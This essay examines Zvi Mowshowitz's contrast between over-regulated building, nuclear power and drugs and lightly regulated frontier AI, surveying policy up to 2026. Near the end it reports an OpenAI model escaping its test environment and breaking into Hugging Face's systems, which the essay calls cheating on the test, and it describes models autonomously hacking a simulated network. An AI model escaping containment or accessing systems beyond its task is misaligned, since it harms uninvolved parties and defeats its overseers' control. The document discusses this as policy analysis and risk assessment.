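# Zvi Mowshowitz on over-regulated building and under-regulated AI

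## What does Mowshowitz say about the rules on AI and on everything else?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers AI in detail in his Substack newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He built much of his readership with regular posts on Covid-19 and turned mostly to AI in early 2023. He also founded Balsa Research, a very small think tank that is working on the Jones Act, a 1920 shipping law, and hopes to work on environmental review and housing later.

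Mowshowitz thinks American rules stop people from building homes, power lines and much else that would make life better. He most fears artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, because he thinks it might kill everyone. Yet for years companies could develop it with hardly anyone's permission.

Much of his complaint is about prior approval, meaning rules that forbid an activity until an authority permits it. The alternative is to allow the activity and punish anyone who does harm.

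### The record from 2023 to 2026

In June 2023 Mowshowitz tried to explain why two people he admired, the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, had published what he thought were bizarrely poor arguments about the dangers of AI. His explanation was the "dial of progress", a single society-wide setting for how freely people may build and invent without permission. A higher setting brings more houses, electricity and technology, along with accidents, lost jobs and upheaval. Lowering it makes life safer in some visible ways, but adds veto points, the people or bodies that can stop a project by refusing or delaying it. Someone who believes in the dial hears a warning about AI as another attempt to turn it down.

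Mowshowitz would have liked to control progress separately in each area, so that a country could build more homes while holding back research that makes viruses more dangerous. But he thought it was partly true that politics has a single dial for all progress. He wrote that if he controlled that dial, he would turn it up as far as it would realistically go, and he accepted that in some possible futures this would get everyone killed sooner.

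He discussed the idea on EconTalk, Russ Roberts's economics podcast, in a conversation recorded that month and published in August 2023. He gave everyday examples of prior approval: an apartment building has to get past dozens of veto points, a road needs environmental reports before anyone lays it, many jobs need a licence, and pilots need a set number of flight hours. These burdens differ, since a trainee pilot knows the requirement and can meet it with time and money, while a developer may spend years on an apartment block and then have one objector stop it.

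By the autumn he was defending mild AI rules against people who shared his dislike of heavy ones. In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, on President Biden's 2023 order about AI, Mowshowitz made fun of critics who concluded from a few reporting duties for giant companies that AI would suffer "the fate of NEPA or IRBs". NEPA is the National Environmental Policy Act, the federal law on environmental review, and IRBs are institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on human subjects. Mowshowitz argued that the order was nowhere near as heavy as either, without defending them.

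That December he wrote about the accelerationists, a loose online movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. They had begun calling people like him enemies of progress. He replied that he and almost everyone else worried about extinction from AI were in the top one per cent for enthusiasm about nuclear power and most other technology. The percentage is rhetorical, but he seems to have regretted that his natural allies against the rules in other fields were putting their energy into AI, the one field where he thought they were wrong.

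He made his fullest statement in a long 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. About forty minutes of the interview, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, cover shipping, environmental review and housing.

The Jones Act allows only American-built, American-owned, American-crewed and American-flagged ships to carry goods between American ports. Mowshowitz calls it the ideal example of a terrible law. His best illustration is liquefied natural gas, which Houston can sell to Europe but cannot send by sea to Boston, because the fleet has no American-built tanker able to carry it. The law bars most of the world's ships from this trade outright rather than requiring an official's permission, so his complaint extends beyond permits. He described a plan to pay for credible studies of the law's cost, draft a replacement, and compensate the fairly small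 number of workers who would lose from the change.

Mowshowitz objects that NEPA requires officials to document a project's effects but not to weigh the harm against the benefit, and that opponents can sue over gaps in the documents until the project stalls. He would replace this process with an independent report on costs and benefits and a vote by a committee of the people affected, with a time limit and no lawsuits. Developers would still need approval before starting, though they would no longer face open-ended delay, so Mowshowitz is less libertarian about building than his rhetoric suggests.

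Mowshowitz thinks towns are the wrong size to decide on housing, because they are large enough to include many objectors but too small to gain much from more homes. He would leave the decision to a state or the nation, or to a single street, where a developer could pay residents to agree. He also wants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy most American mortgages, to put pressure on towns that restrict building. Suppose a house in Palo Alto sells for $800,000 but would sell for $500,000 if the town allowed a reasonable amount of building. The two companies would treat it as worth $500,000 and back a loan of at most 80 per cent of that, or $400,000. Buyers would have to find the other $400,000 themselves, so prices would fall and homeowners would have a reason to let the town build.

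He discusses nuclear power and drug approval much more briefly in these sources. In the December 2023 post, he mentions nuclear power mainly to show which side he is on. Balsa Research's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, as something only the federal government can fix and as an area where outsiders might contribute. He is more interested in the FDA than this brief coverage suggests, since his pandemic posts repeatedly attacked it for delaying vaccines, tests and treatments.

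Balsa remains tiny. Balsa Research's *Keeping Up Against the Joneses* (2025), a fundraising letter, puts the year's spending at about $143,000. Mowshowitz advises unpaid. The two economic studies Balsa had paid for were still unfinished. Balsa does not work on AI because Mowshowitz judged that several good organisations already did and another would add little.

His account of AI had to change in 2025 and 2026 because the government's behaviour changed. He liked the White House's 2025 plan for AI better than he expected, and in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* he praised its proposals while trying to ignore the rhetoric around them. He was still finding small signs of the single dial in February 2026, when he wrote in *Monthly Roundup 39* that it no longer surprised him that Senator Ed Markey both opposed repealing the Jones Act and attacked Waymo's driverless taxis.

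In spring 2026 the White House told the developer Anthropic not to give more companies access to Mythos, a model with alarming hacking ability, and began to consider requiring labs to get permission before releasing any highly capable new model. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Mowshowitz called such a system good, and eventually necessary, for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the training that produces them. He wanted it to cover only the biggest models from the leading labs, under formal procedures that officials would find hard to abuse, but he expected improvisation. He also granted that the usual objections to requiring permission apply to AI, since the public gets useful tools later and well-connected firms get them first.

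On 2 June President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary tests, under which the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, Mowshowitz called this effectively mandatory licensing, because no lab acting in its own interest would decline. However, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights emphasised in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that, under one clause, nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

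Mowshowitz's reading is about leverage more than law, and the Mythos episode supports it, because Anthropic obeyed even though the White House's authority was unclear. But "licensing" still suggests more control than he describes. The tests cover only hacking ability, and he complained that they ignore other threats, including superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and do nothing about models that a company uses only internally. He can no longer say that AI escapes permission altogether, but he can say that its approval system is newer, more hurried and less extensive than housing's.

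### How stagnation feeds the race

Mowshowitz links his two complaints with a causal argument, much of it borrowed. He takes the contrast between atoms and bits from the investor Peter Thiel, who argues that since about the 1970s invention has flourished in computing and slowed in most physical industries, in large part because governments regulated the physical world heavily and left software alone. He takes the idea of a long slowdown from Cowen, who argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that American living standards had been rising much more slowly since the early 1970s.

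In Mowshowitz's account, people who want to build housing, power plants or new medicines are repeatedly refused permission or wait years for it. Software developers don't face these delays, so talent and money go into software. After a few decades, the physical economy is sluggish and AI begins to look like the last hope for growth. People who see AI that way will resist limits on it, even limits aimed only at extinction risk, the chance that a technology ends humanity and leaves nobody to correct the mistake.

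Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Mowshowitz attributed that reasoning to Cowen and acknowledged its appeal. He said it gets very hard to tell people no if AI is "the only game in town".

In June 2023, Mowshowitz imagined two dials, one for AI capabilities and one for everything else. He guessed that turning the second all the way up would ease the pressure to keep the first one high, because a country that was doing fine without AI could develop it slowly. Mowshowitz (2023) added in *Balsa Update and General Thank You* that a saner world would be better equipped for AI, and that its people would know they could make sensible decisions.

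In the 2024 interview, Mowshowitz also makes a version of the argument about the general public. Someone who cannot afford a house or children, and who expects the climate to collapse anyway, has little reason to care when a stranger warns that AI may end the world. That person might listen if they had a future worth protecting. Campaigners who had helped people buy homes would also be harder to dismiss as indifferent to ordinary lives. This version doesn't depend on the one about technologists, because cheaper housing might make voters more cautious about AI without changing any engineer's ambitions.

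His evidence for any of this is thin and consists mostly of what a few prominent people argue. Cowen's case suggests that at least one influential economist reasons this way, but we can't infer from it how many researchers and investors do. They may have gone into AI because it pays, because they find it fascinating, or because a rival would otherwise get there first, and legalising apartments wouldn't weaken any of those motives.

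Mowshowitz also draws a parallel with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who set out to teach people to think clearly so that they would later grasp the danger. Mowshowitz believes this worked. But Yudkowsky's readers chose him as a teacher, so the fact that they came to share his worries is weak evidence that better reasoning would have the same effect on other people, and even weaker evidence that lower rents would.

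Cowen's book is also weak support for Mowshowitz's argument. It attributes the slowdown in growth mostly to the exhaustion of easy gains from free land, educating bright people who had never had any schooling, and the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. If that is the main cause, looser rules would raise growth by less than Mowshowitz hopes, and AI would still look like the last hope.

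Some of this is testable. Researchers could ask people at AI companies what they would have worked on if building things were easier, and whether they tried it first. Pollsters could compare renters who have given up on buying with similar people who own homes, and see which group worries more about AI. Better still, they could track opinion on AI in cities where a burst of construction lowers rents. China looks like a problem for the theory, since it builds railways and power stations far faster than the United States does and still pursues AI hard, though rivalry with the United States might explain that.

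Another difficulty is that AI needs buildings and electricity, so loosening the rules on "everything else" can also speed up AI, which he wants to slow. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes how the White House issued its 2025 plan together with an executive order on faster federal permits for data centres and their energy supply. Loosening of that kind helps AI developers first. Any calming effect from cheaper homes would come later, and the converse works only if that effect comes in time.

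## How heavily are housing, nuclear power, drugs and AI regulated today?

The law has changed on both sides of Mowshowitz's contrast between building and AI since he first drew it. Building an apartment block or a reactor, or selling a new medicine, still requires prior official approval, although governments have loosened all three sets of rules since 2025. No American law requires approval for a frontier AI model, but states have begun to make developers disclose risks and report accidents.

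### Housing and environmental review

A housing developer usually needs two permissions from local government. Planning approval allows the building on the site, and a building permit confirms that the design meets fire, structural and plumbing codes. Cities may readily approve a plan that fits the zoning, but many keep the power to refuse or shrink a project that follows every written rule.

In 2023, California's housing department found that a project in San Francisco typically took 523 days to get planning approval and another 605 to get building permits, the longest waits in the state. Those totals include time developers spent redesigning buildings or looking for money, so officials did not cause all of the delay.

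Joseph Gyourko and Jacob Krimmel estimated the cost of the restrictions in a 2021 study of 24 metropolitan areas, *The Impact of Local Residential Land Use Restrictions on Land Values*. They compared what builders paid for vacant land with what homeowners would pay for a slightly larger garden. If owners could freely sell spare land for new houses, the two prices should be about the same. The gap on a quarter-acre plot was roughly $400,000 around San Francisco and between $150,000 and $200,000 in Los Angeles, New York and Seattle. The method's main weakness is that it attributes the whole gap to regulation, even though the garden price comes from comparing houses that may differ in ways the data miss.

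Construction has also become less efficient. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the US Construction Sector* (2023) that output per construction worker was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Land-use rules may have contributed, but nobody has shown that they caused most of the decline.

Some of the rules are worth having. Building codes protect people from fires and collapsing walls. Even *Who regulates the regulators?*, an essay from Roots of Progress, a group that campaigns for faster technological progress, mentions them as rules that seem to have made people safer without destroying an industry. Zoning is harder to defend because, although it keeps factories away from homes, much of it only protects residents from having more neighbours.

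States have begun to overrule their cities on housing. In June 2025 California exempted most new housing on urban land from its environmental review law. Another California law has allowed taller apartment buildings near major transit stops since July 2026, regardless of local zoning. Texas has let developers put apartments on commercial land in its larger cities since September 2025. Builders still need permits under these laws, but cities have fewer grounds to refuse them.

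Federal environmental review under NEPA matters less for housing than for power lines, pipelines and roads, because it applies only where a federal agency pays for a project or has to permit it. The economist Eli Dourado, quoted by Roots of Progress, found that the 136 full impact statements finished in 2020 took 4.8 years on average. But full statements are the worst case. Agencies handle about 95 per cent of decisions through exemptions that need little paperwork, and the 4.8 years include time spent waiting for funding or other permits.

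The 2020 figure also comes from a stricter system than today's. Congress set a two-year limit for full statements in 2023. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much a review must cover, which weakens the lawsuits Mowshowitz complains about. The White House has also withdrawn the government-wide rules on how agencies carry out reviews, and a July 2025 law lets developers pay for a faster review.

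### Nuclear power

Nobody can build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The commission examines the design, the site, the security and the operators' training, and its inspectors monitor construction. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, says it spent about $500 million and two million labour hours getting one design certified, though some of that money paid for engineering the company would have needed anyway.

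Roots of Progress blames fast-changing rules in the late 1960s and early 1970s for most of the rise in the cost of American reactors. It especially criticizes the NRC's principle that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable" and not merely below a fixed limit. If a company finds a way to run its reactor more cheaply, the regulator can decide that a further safety measure is now reasonable, and the saving disappears. But the essay also concedes that other countries and the US Navy follow the same principle, some of them more sensibly, so the wording alone can't be what made American reactors expensive.

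In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes of rising costs by breaking down the cost of American plants item by item over five decades. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers at recent plants were as little as a thirteenth as productive as the industry had expected. However, this kind of accounting can count a cost of regulation as low productivity, because workers stand idle when a regulator demands a change halfway through construction.

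A nuclear project can run into serious trouble even after it is licensed, as the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia did. The NRC licensed them in 2012, after about four years of review. Construction then ran about seven years late, and the cost rose from an expected $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The builders had started before the design was finished, and the main contractor went bankrupt in 2017. Every year of delay also added interest, which is a large part of the cost of any plant that takes a decade to build.

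The rules on nuclear power exist because a bad accident can spread radioactive material over a wide area. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, but little radiation escaped, largely because the containment building held.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider the radiation principle, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. Reviews have already sped up. In December 2025 NRC staff completed their safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. Companies still need a licence to build, and getting one faster won't by itself prevent construction delays and cost overruns like those at Vogtle.

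### Medicines

A drug company needs permission to test a drug on people and again to sell it. The FDA can stop a trial before it starts, and an ethics committee must also approve it. After the trials, the company has to convince the FDA that the drug is safe and works. The agency aims to finish this final review in ten months, or six for urgent drugs. Most of the time goes to the trials, which often take six years or more.

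*Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) puts the median cost of a new drug at $985 million, including the cost of failures and of tying up capital for years. Wouters and his colleagues found public figures for only 63 of the 355 drugs the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, mostly from smaller firms. More importantly, $985 million is the cost of developing a drug, not the cost of regulation. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, usually because they don't work or turn out to be harmful, and doctors and insurers would want evidence from trials even without the FDA. Roots of Progress cites a well-known paper in which Jack Scannell and colleagues list cautious regulators as only one of four reasons drug research keeps getting more expensive.

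In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) tested more directly whether the FDA demands too much evidence. They weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. The usual standard accepts a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they calculated that the best figure was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, so the FDA was slightly too lenient. The results depend heavily on the values given to different harms, but they suggest that the FDA's main mistake is applying one standard to very different diseases.

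The FDA became this strict in steps, and Roots of Progress describes each one as a response to a disaster or a near miss. A 1906 law let officials punish fraud but gave them no power to review drugs before sale. In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, though a drug was approved automatically if the FDA didn't answer within 60 days. Then thalidomide, a sedative that European doctors gave to pregnant women, harmed about 10,000 babies. The FDA had kept it off the American market, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work and ended automatic approval.

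The essay attributes this pattern to blame. Regulators are blamed when they approve something harmful, but rarely when they delay something useful, because the people who would have benefited rarely find out. A former FDA official recalled that in the early 1980s the FDA's reviewers were ready to recommend approving human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

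The explanation is persuasive but incomplete. Caution was right with thalidomide, and the reforms since 2025 show that politicians can loosen rules when they want to. In June 2025 the FDA began offering reviews of one or two months for products it considers national priorities. In early 2026 its leaders said that one major trial, instead of two, would normally be enough. Both changes are agency policies that a later commissioner could reverse, and companies must still prove that a drug works.

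### What the law requires of AI developers

American law does not require companies to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model. The closest equivalent is the voluntary testing that President Trump set up in June 2026, which Mowshowitz considers effectively a licensing system. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency uses secret criteria to decide which models are dangerous enough at hacking to qualify. The law firm also thinks the tests could become compulsory in practice. The White House, however, said in a statement quoted by PBS, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

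In September six AI companies signed another agreement with the president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarizing the terms as requiring the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

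Binding rules on AI come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws allow a developer to release a model that worries officials, as long as it has made the required disclosures honestly.

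The European Union goes further. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks and reduce those risks. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them and, in serious cases, order a model off the market. The Act also requires a formal check before sale for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, though suppliers often do this themselves. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for these uses to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

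China requires a form of prior approval for many AI chatbots. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering them to the public. The assessment is largely about political content, so it does little about the dangers that worry Mowshowitz. But the requirement contradicts Trump's claim in July 2026 that China has "virtually no controls", a clip of which was broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*.

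Trump has also tried to stop American states from making AI rules. In a December 2025 executive order, he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. But an executive order can't repeal state laws, which only Congress or the courts can override. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were passing more AI laws. The White House has asked Congress for a single national standard, but that remains a proposal.

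Congress has been slow to regulate AI. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. In July, sponsors from both parties introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

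The most demanding plan comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic. He asked for compulsory testing in June 2026, and in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the labs, limits on AI improving itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced work. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), a technology commentator's summary, explains that the government could block a training run as well as a release, and calls this close to a "license to train". That would be prior approval in the full sense. The plan is so far one executive's outline, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

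Whether any such law has force will depend on its details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another proposal, under which a federal centre would have to evaluate each frontier model but could not block it, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The 1938 drug law had a similar deadline, but it allowed the FDA to refuse a drug.

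General law applies to AI companies too. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion because it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries, although the judge had ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers who used their chatbots. Such laws can have a strong effect without requiring companies to get permission first. Roots of Progress credits a change in liability law with pushing American factories in the early twentieth century to cut injuries by about 90 per cent.

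### Where AI already needs permission

AI needs prior approval to work in a licensed profession. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review, sets out the conditions. The software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the software's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

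A developer can therefore release a far more capable model that discusses any disease, but needs the state's permission before software can prescribe an acne cream. The difference makes some sense, because the law has long controlled prescribing and has no equivalent category for general intelligence. Utah's conditions also loosen as the pilot goes on, whereas the FDA's requirements tightened over time.

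A company that wants to build a data centre also usually needs local zoning approval, building permits, air-quality permits for its generators, and a connection to the electricity grid. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre before it had an air permit, and the county issued one for 15 turbines in July 2025. The federal government has tried to speed up its own permits, but it can't overrule a town's zoning, and residents in many places are now campaigning against new sites.

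These permits slow AI by limiting how quickly companies can add computing power. The officials who grant them look at noise, water and exhaust fumes, and have no reason to ask whether the model inside could help somebody build a weapon. Congress has had a similar focus. In late September, News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a weak one about electricity bills.

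### The sandwich comparison

The best-known version of the contrast compares AI with sandwiches. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a London conference in September 2023 that "Even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems", as Fortune reported. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Democracy Now! a longer version in July 2026. Tegmark imagines that a health inspector finds 18 rats in his kitchen and forbids him to sell sandwiches. He offers instead to release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, an AI that can make bioweapons for terrorists, and superintelligent robots he can't control, and the inspector has to admit that all of this is legal.

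Tegmark is right that an inspector can close a kitchen before anyone falls ill and that no American official has the same clear power over an AI lab. But the word "legal" goes too far. California has had safety rules for companion chatbots since January 2026, SB 53 would require a large developer to report on the risks of a frontier model, and knowingly helping terrorists get a weapon is a crime whatever tool is used. Tegmark went further in a CNBC interview, summarised by MIT News, calling AI the only "completely unregulated" industry. Russell's remark was closer to the truth when he made it, because SB 53 did not yet exist and no federal law had been written specifically to control AI.

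The comparison also makes it hard to tell how much regulation Tegmark wants. Restaurant inspections are cheap and take an afternoon, and Roots of Progress lists them with building codes as rules that seem to work. Drug trials take years, yet Tegmark told Democracy Now! that AI companies should face the same treatment as restaurants and drug companies. Fortune (2025) reports that he had earlier called for "an FDA for AI".

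AI is "unregulated" only in the sense that some countries don't require prior approval of the models themselves. An American company can train and release a frontier model without a licence, while reactor builders and drug makers need approval for their products. The company must still comply with disclosure laws in California and soon New York, and with European regulations if it sells in Europe, and it can be sued if it harms someone.

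## Is it consistent to want fewer rules for building and more for advanced AI?

Mowshowitz can consistently want looser rules on housing and drugs but tighter ones on AI, provided he judges them all by one standard, and there is a sensible standard that supports those positions. It is harder to tell whether the positions are right, because that depends on how dangerous AI is and on whether regulators would make it safer.

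### The argument from irreversible harm

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules on an activity should be stricter the more harm it could do, the further the harm could spread, and the harder it would be to undo.
2. Homes, reactors and medicines can do serious harm, but the harm is limited and people can correct their mistakes.
3. AI that escaped human control might do unlimited harm that nobody could undo.
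4. The same standard therefore supports looser rules for homes, reactors and medicines, and stricter ones for the most advanced AI.

The first premise also supports strict control of research that makes viruses more dangerous, which Mowshowitz wants too, so it isn't specific to AI. In *The Dial of Progress* (2023), the essay that introduced his single dial, he wrote that "Progress is no use if you are dead." He credited even the dial's believers with wanting, ideally, to favour progress almost everywhere and make a narrow exception for extinction risk.

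The second premise fits thalidomide better than it fits nuclear reactors. Nothing could undo the harm to the babies whose mothers took the drug, but governments could withdraw it and rewrite the law. But the knowledge and materials behind reactors can also help a country build bombs, which is harder to fit under the premise. *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024) is an exchange between Clara Collier, editor of the magazine Asterisk, and Jason Crawford, founder of Roots of Progress. Collier called America's overregulation of nuclear power a terrible mistake, but thought the public's fear had grown out of reasonable worries about nuclear weapons. The premise is easier to defend if it covers only reactor accidents, with separate, stricter rules for the spread of weapons.

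Matthew Yglesias, a journalist who has long argued for more housing, has made much the same case in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He agrees that technology has, on the whole, made life enormously better, but calls it the "techno-optimist's fallacy" to conclude that every new technology must be good. His counterexample is fentanyl, which producers have learned to make and distribute far more efficiently, to almost nobody's benefit. He is angry at the activists who helped make nuclear reactors uneconomic in the 1970s, but says some regulation is still needed to stop power plants from dumping their waste.

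On AI, he asks readers to imagine that technologically advanced aliens will land tomorrow. Most people would be both excited and scared, and they couldn't tell which feeling was right just from being enthusiastic about technology in general.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at a right-leaning think tank, argues in his *Ninety-five Theses on AI* (2024) that a person can want to accelerate housing, transport and health care and still worry about AI. He favors targeted oversight of the few labs trying to build AGI and deregulation of most other things. He considers most proposed AI rules premature or badly designed. The tests and disclosures he supports would apply to training runs that cost more than $100 million, and he doesn't think complying would add much to that cost.

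Yglesias and Hammond make the position look coherent, but they don't prove the third premise. Yglesias says he isn't qualified to judge whether the labs are close to superintelligence. If AI can't escape human control, or could do only limited damage if it did, it belongs with medicines under the standard.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make it clearer what the third premise has to establish. Suppose a safety review delays a powerful AI system by a year, and call the benefit that people lose in that year B. The delay is worth it when:

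(reduction in the chance of disaster) × (size of the loss) > B

| Size of the loss | Reduction in the chance of disaster | Expected loss avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10B | 1 percentage point | 0.1B | Build |
| 1,000B | 1 percentage point | 10B | Wait |
| 1,000B | 0.05 percentage points | 0.5B | Build |

A limited accident belongs in the first row and extinction in the second. The review reduces the risk by the same amount in both, but it is worthwhile only in the second because the loss is so much larger. In the third row the danger is as great as in the second, but the review hardly reduces it, so the year's delay isn't worthwhile. When the loss is 1,000B, a year's delay has to cut the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

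The formula is easy to abuse. Someone who counts every person who might ever live can make the loss so large that even a tiny reduction in risk justifies a delay, and the same calculation will justify another delay next year. It is more sensible to estimate what each extra year would achieve, such as better tests or stronger security, and to end the delay when another year would achieve very little.

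Crawford says people in his movement distrust such calculations and often refuse to put a probability on AI doom because there are too many unknowns. Collier replied that forecasting isn't hopeless, since the arguments for AI risk mostly start from existing technology and project what it might do over the next few years or decades. Even without a probability, someone has to decide whether to let a company go ahead, and anyone who does let it is also assuming something about the risk.

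B may be very large. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen argues that slowing AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". His examples include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, gives figures for road deaths in his 2026 Persuasion essay *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and Kaplan believes that self-driving vehicles could cut that number by 80 to 90 per cent.

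A delay that caused hundreds of thousands of deaths would need a very good reason. But a rule on frontier models needn't affect self-driving cars, which rely on specialised systems and already carry passengers. The relevant deaths are those that only the newest general models would prevent, perhaps by speeding up medical research, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there are. Andreessen's charge of murder also leaves out the lives a delay would save if it prevented an AI disaster.

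### How dangerous is advanced AI?

The clearest recent evidence concerns hacking. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute's staff had not planted any route into the network, so the models had to find their own. OpenAI's two Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The institute had reported the first model to get through its simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

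GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The article also gives reasons for caution: the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously, saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

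These results are alarming for a bank or a hospital, but they are only indirect evidence about extinction. The models attacked because testers told them to, so the test measured skill and couldn't show whether a model would act against people without being told to. A company can also rebuild a hacked network, so this kind of harm is closer to a reactor accident than to the end of humanity. But the results weaken the hope that dangerous abilities will arrive slowly enough for people to study them first.

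Another incident from 2026 is more relevant to the worry about control. During a security test, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kaplan treats this as obedience, because OpenAI had disabled the safeguards and asked for advanced attacks, and the model finished its task and reported back. He concludes that AI has no goals of its own.

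But the model was cheating on the test, and it broke into a company that had nothing to do with the test. People who fear losing control of AI worry that a system will pursue the goal it was given by means its makers tried to rule out, and this was a small example. The AI doesn't have to become conscious or hate anyone for that to happen.

Neil Chilson, a lawyer and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, makes a more careful sceptical case in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. The article reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt to AI research. Chilson says their definition of intelligence, as both predicting the world and steering it, assumes their conclusion, since an economist can understand a market without directing it. In his account, language models only predict, while engineers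 write the parts that set goals and carry out plans, using methods that people can inspect. He also expects markets, societies and ecosystems to constrain even a superintelligent AI, because nobody can fully predict how they will react.

The point about definitions is good, and it weakens the claim that disaster is certain. But Chilson's account of the technology is out of date. Companies now train the models themselves to plan and act over long tasks, and the Astra models selected their own route into the network. His argument about complexity is also weaker than it looks, because wrecking something takes less foresight than running it. For example, someone can release a deadly virus without being able to predict the stock market.

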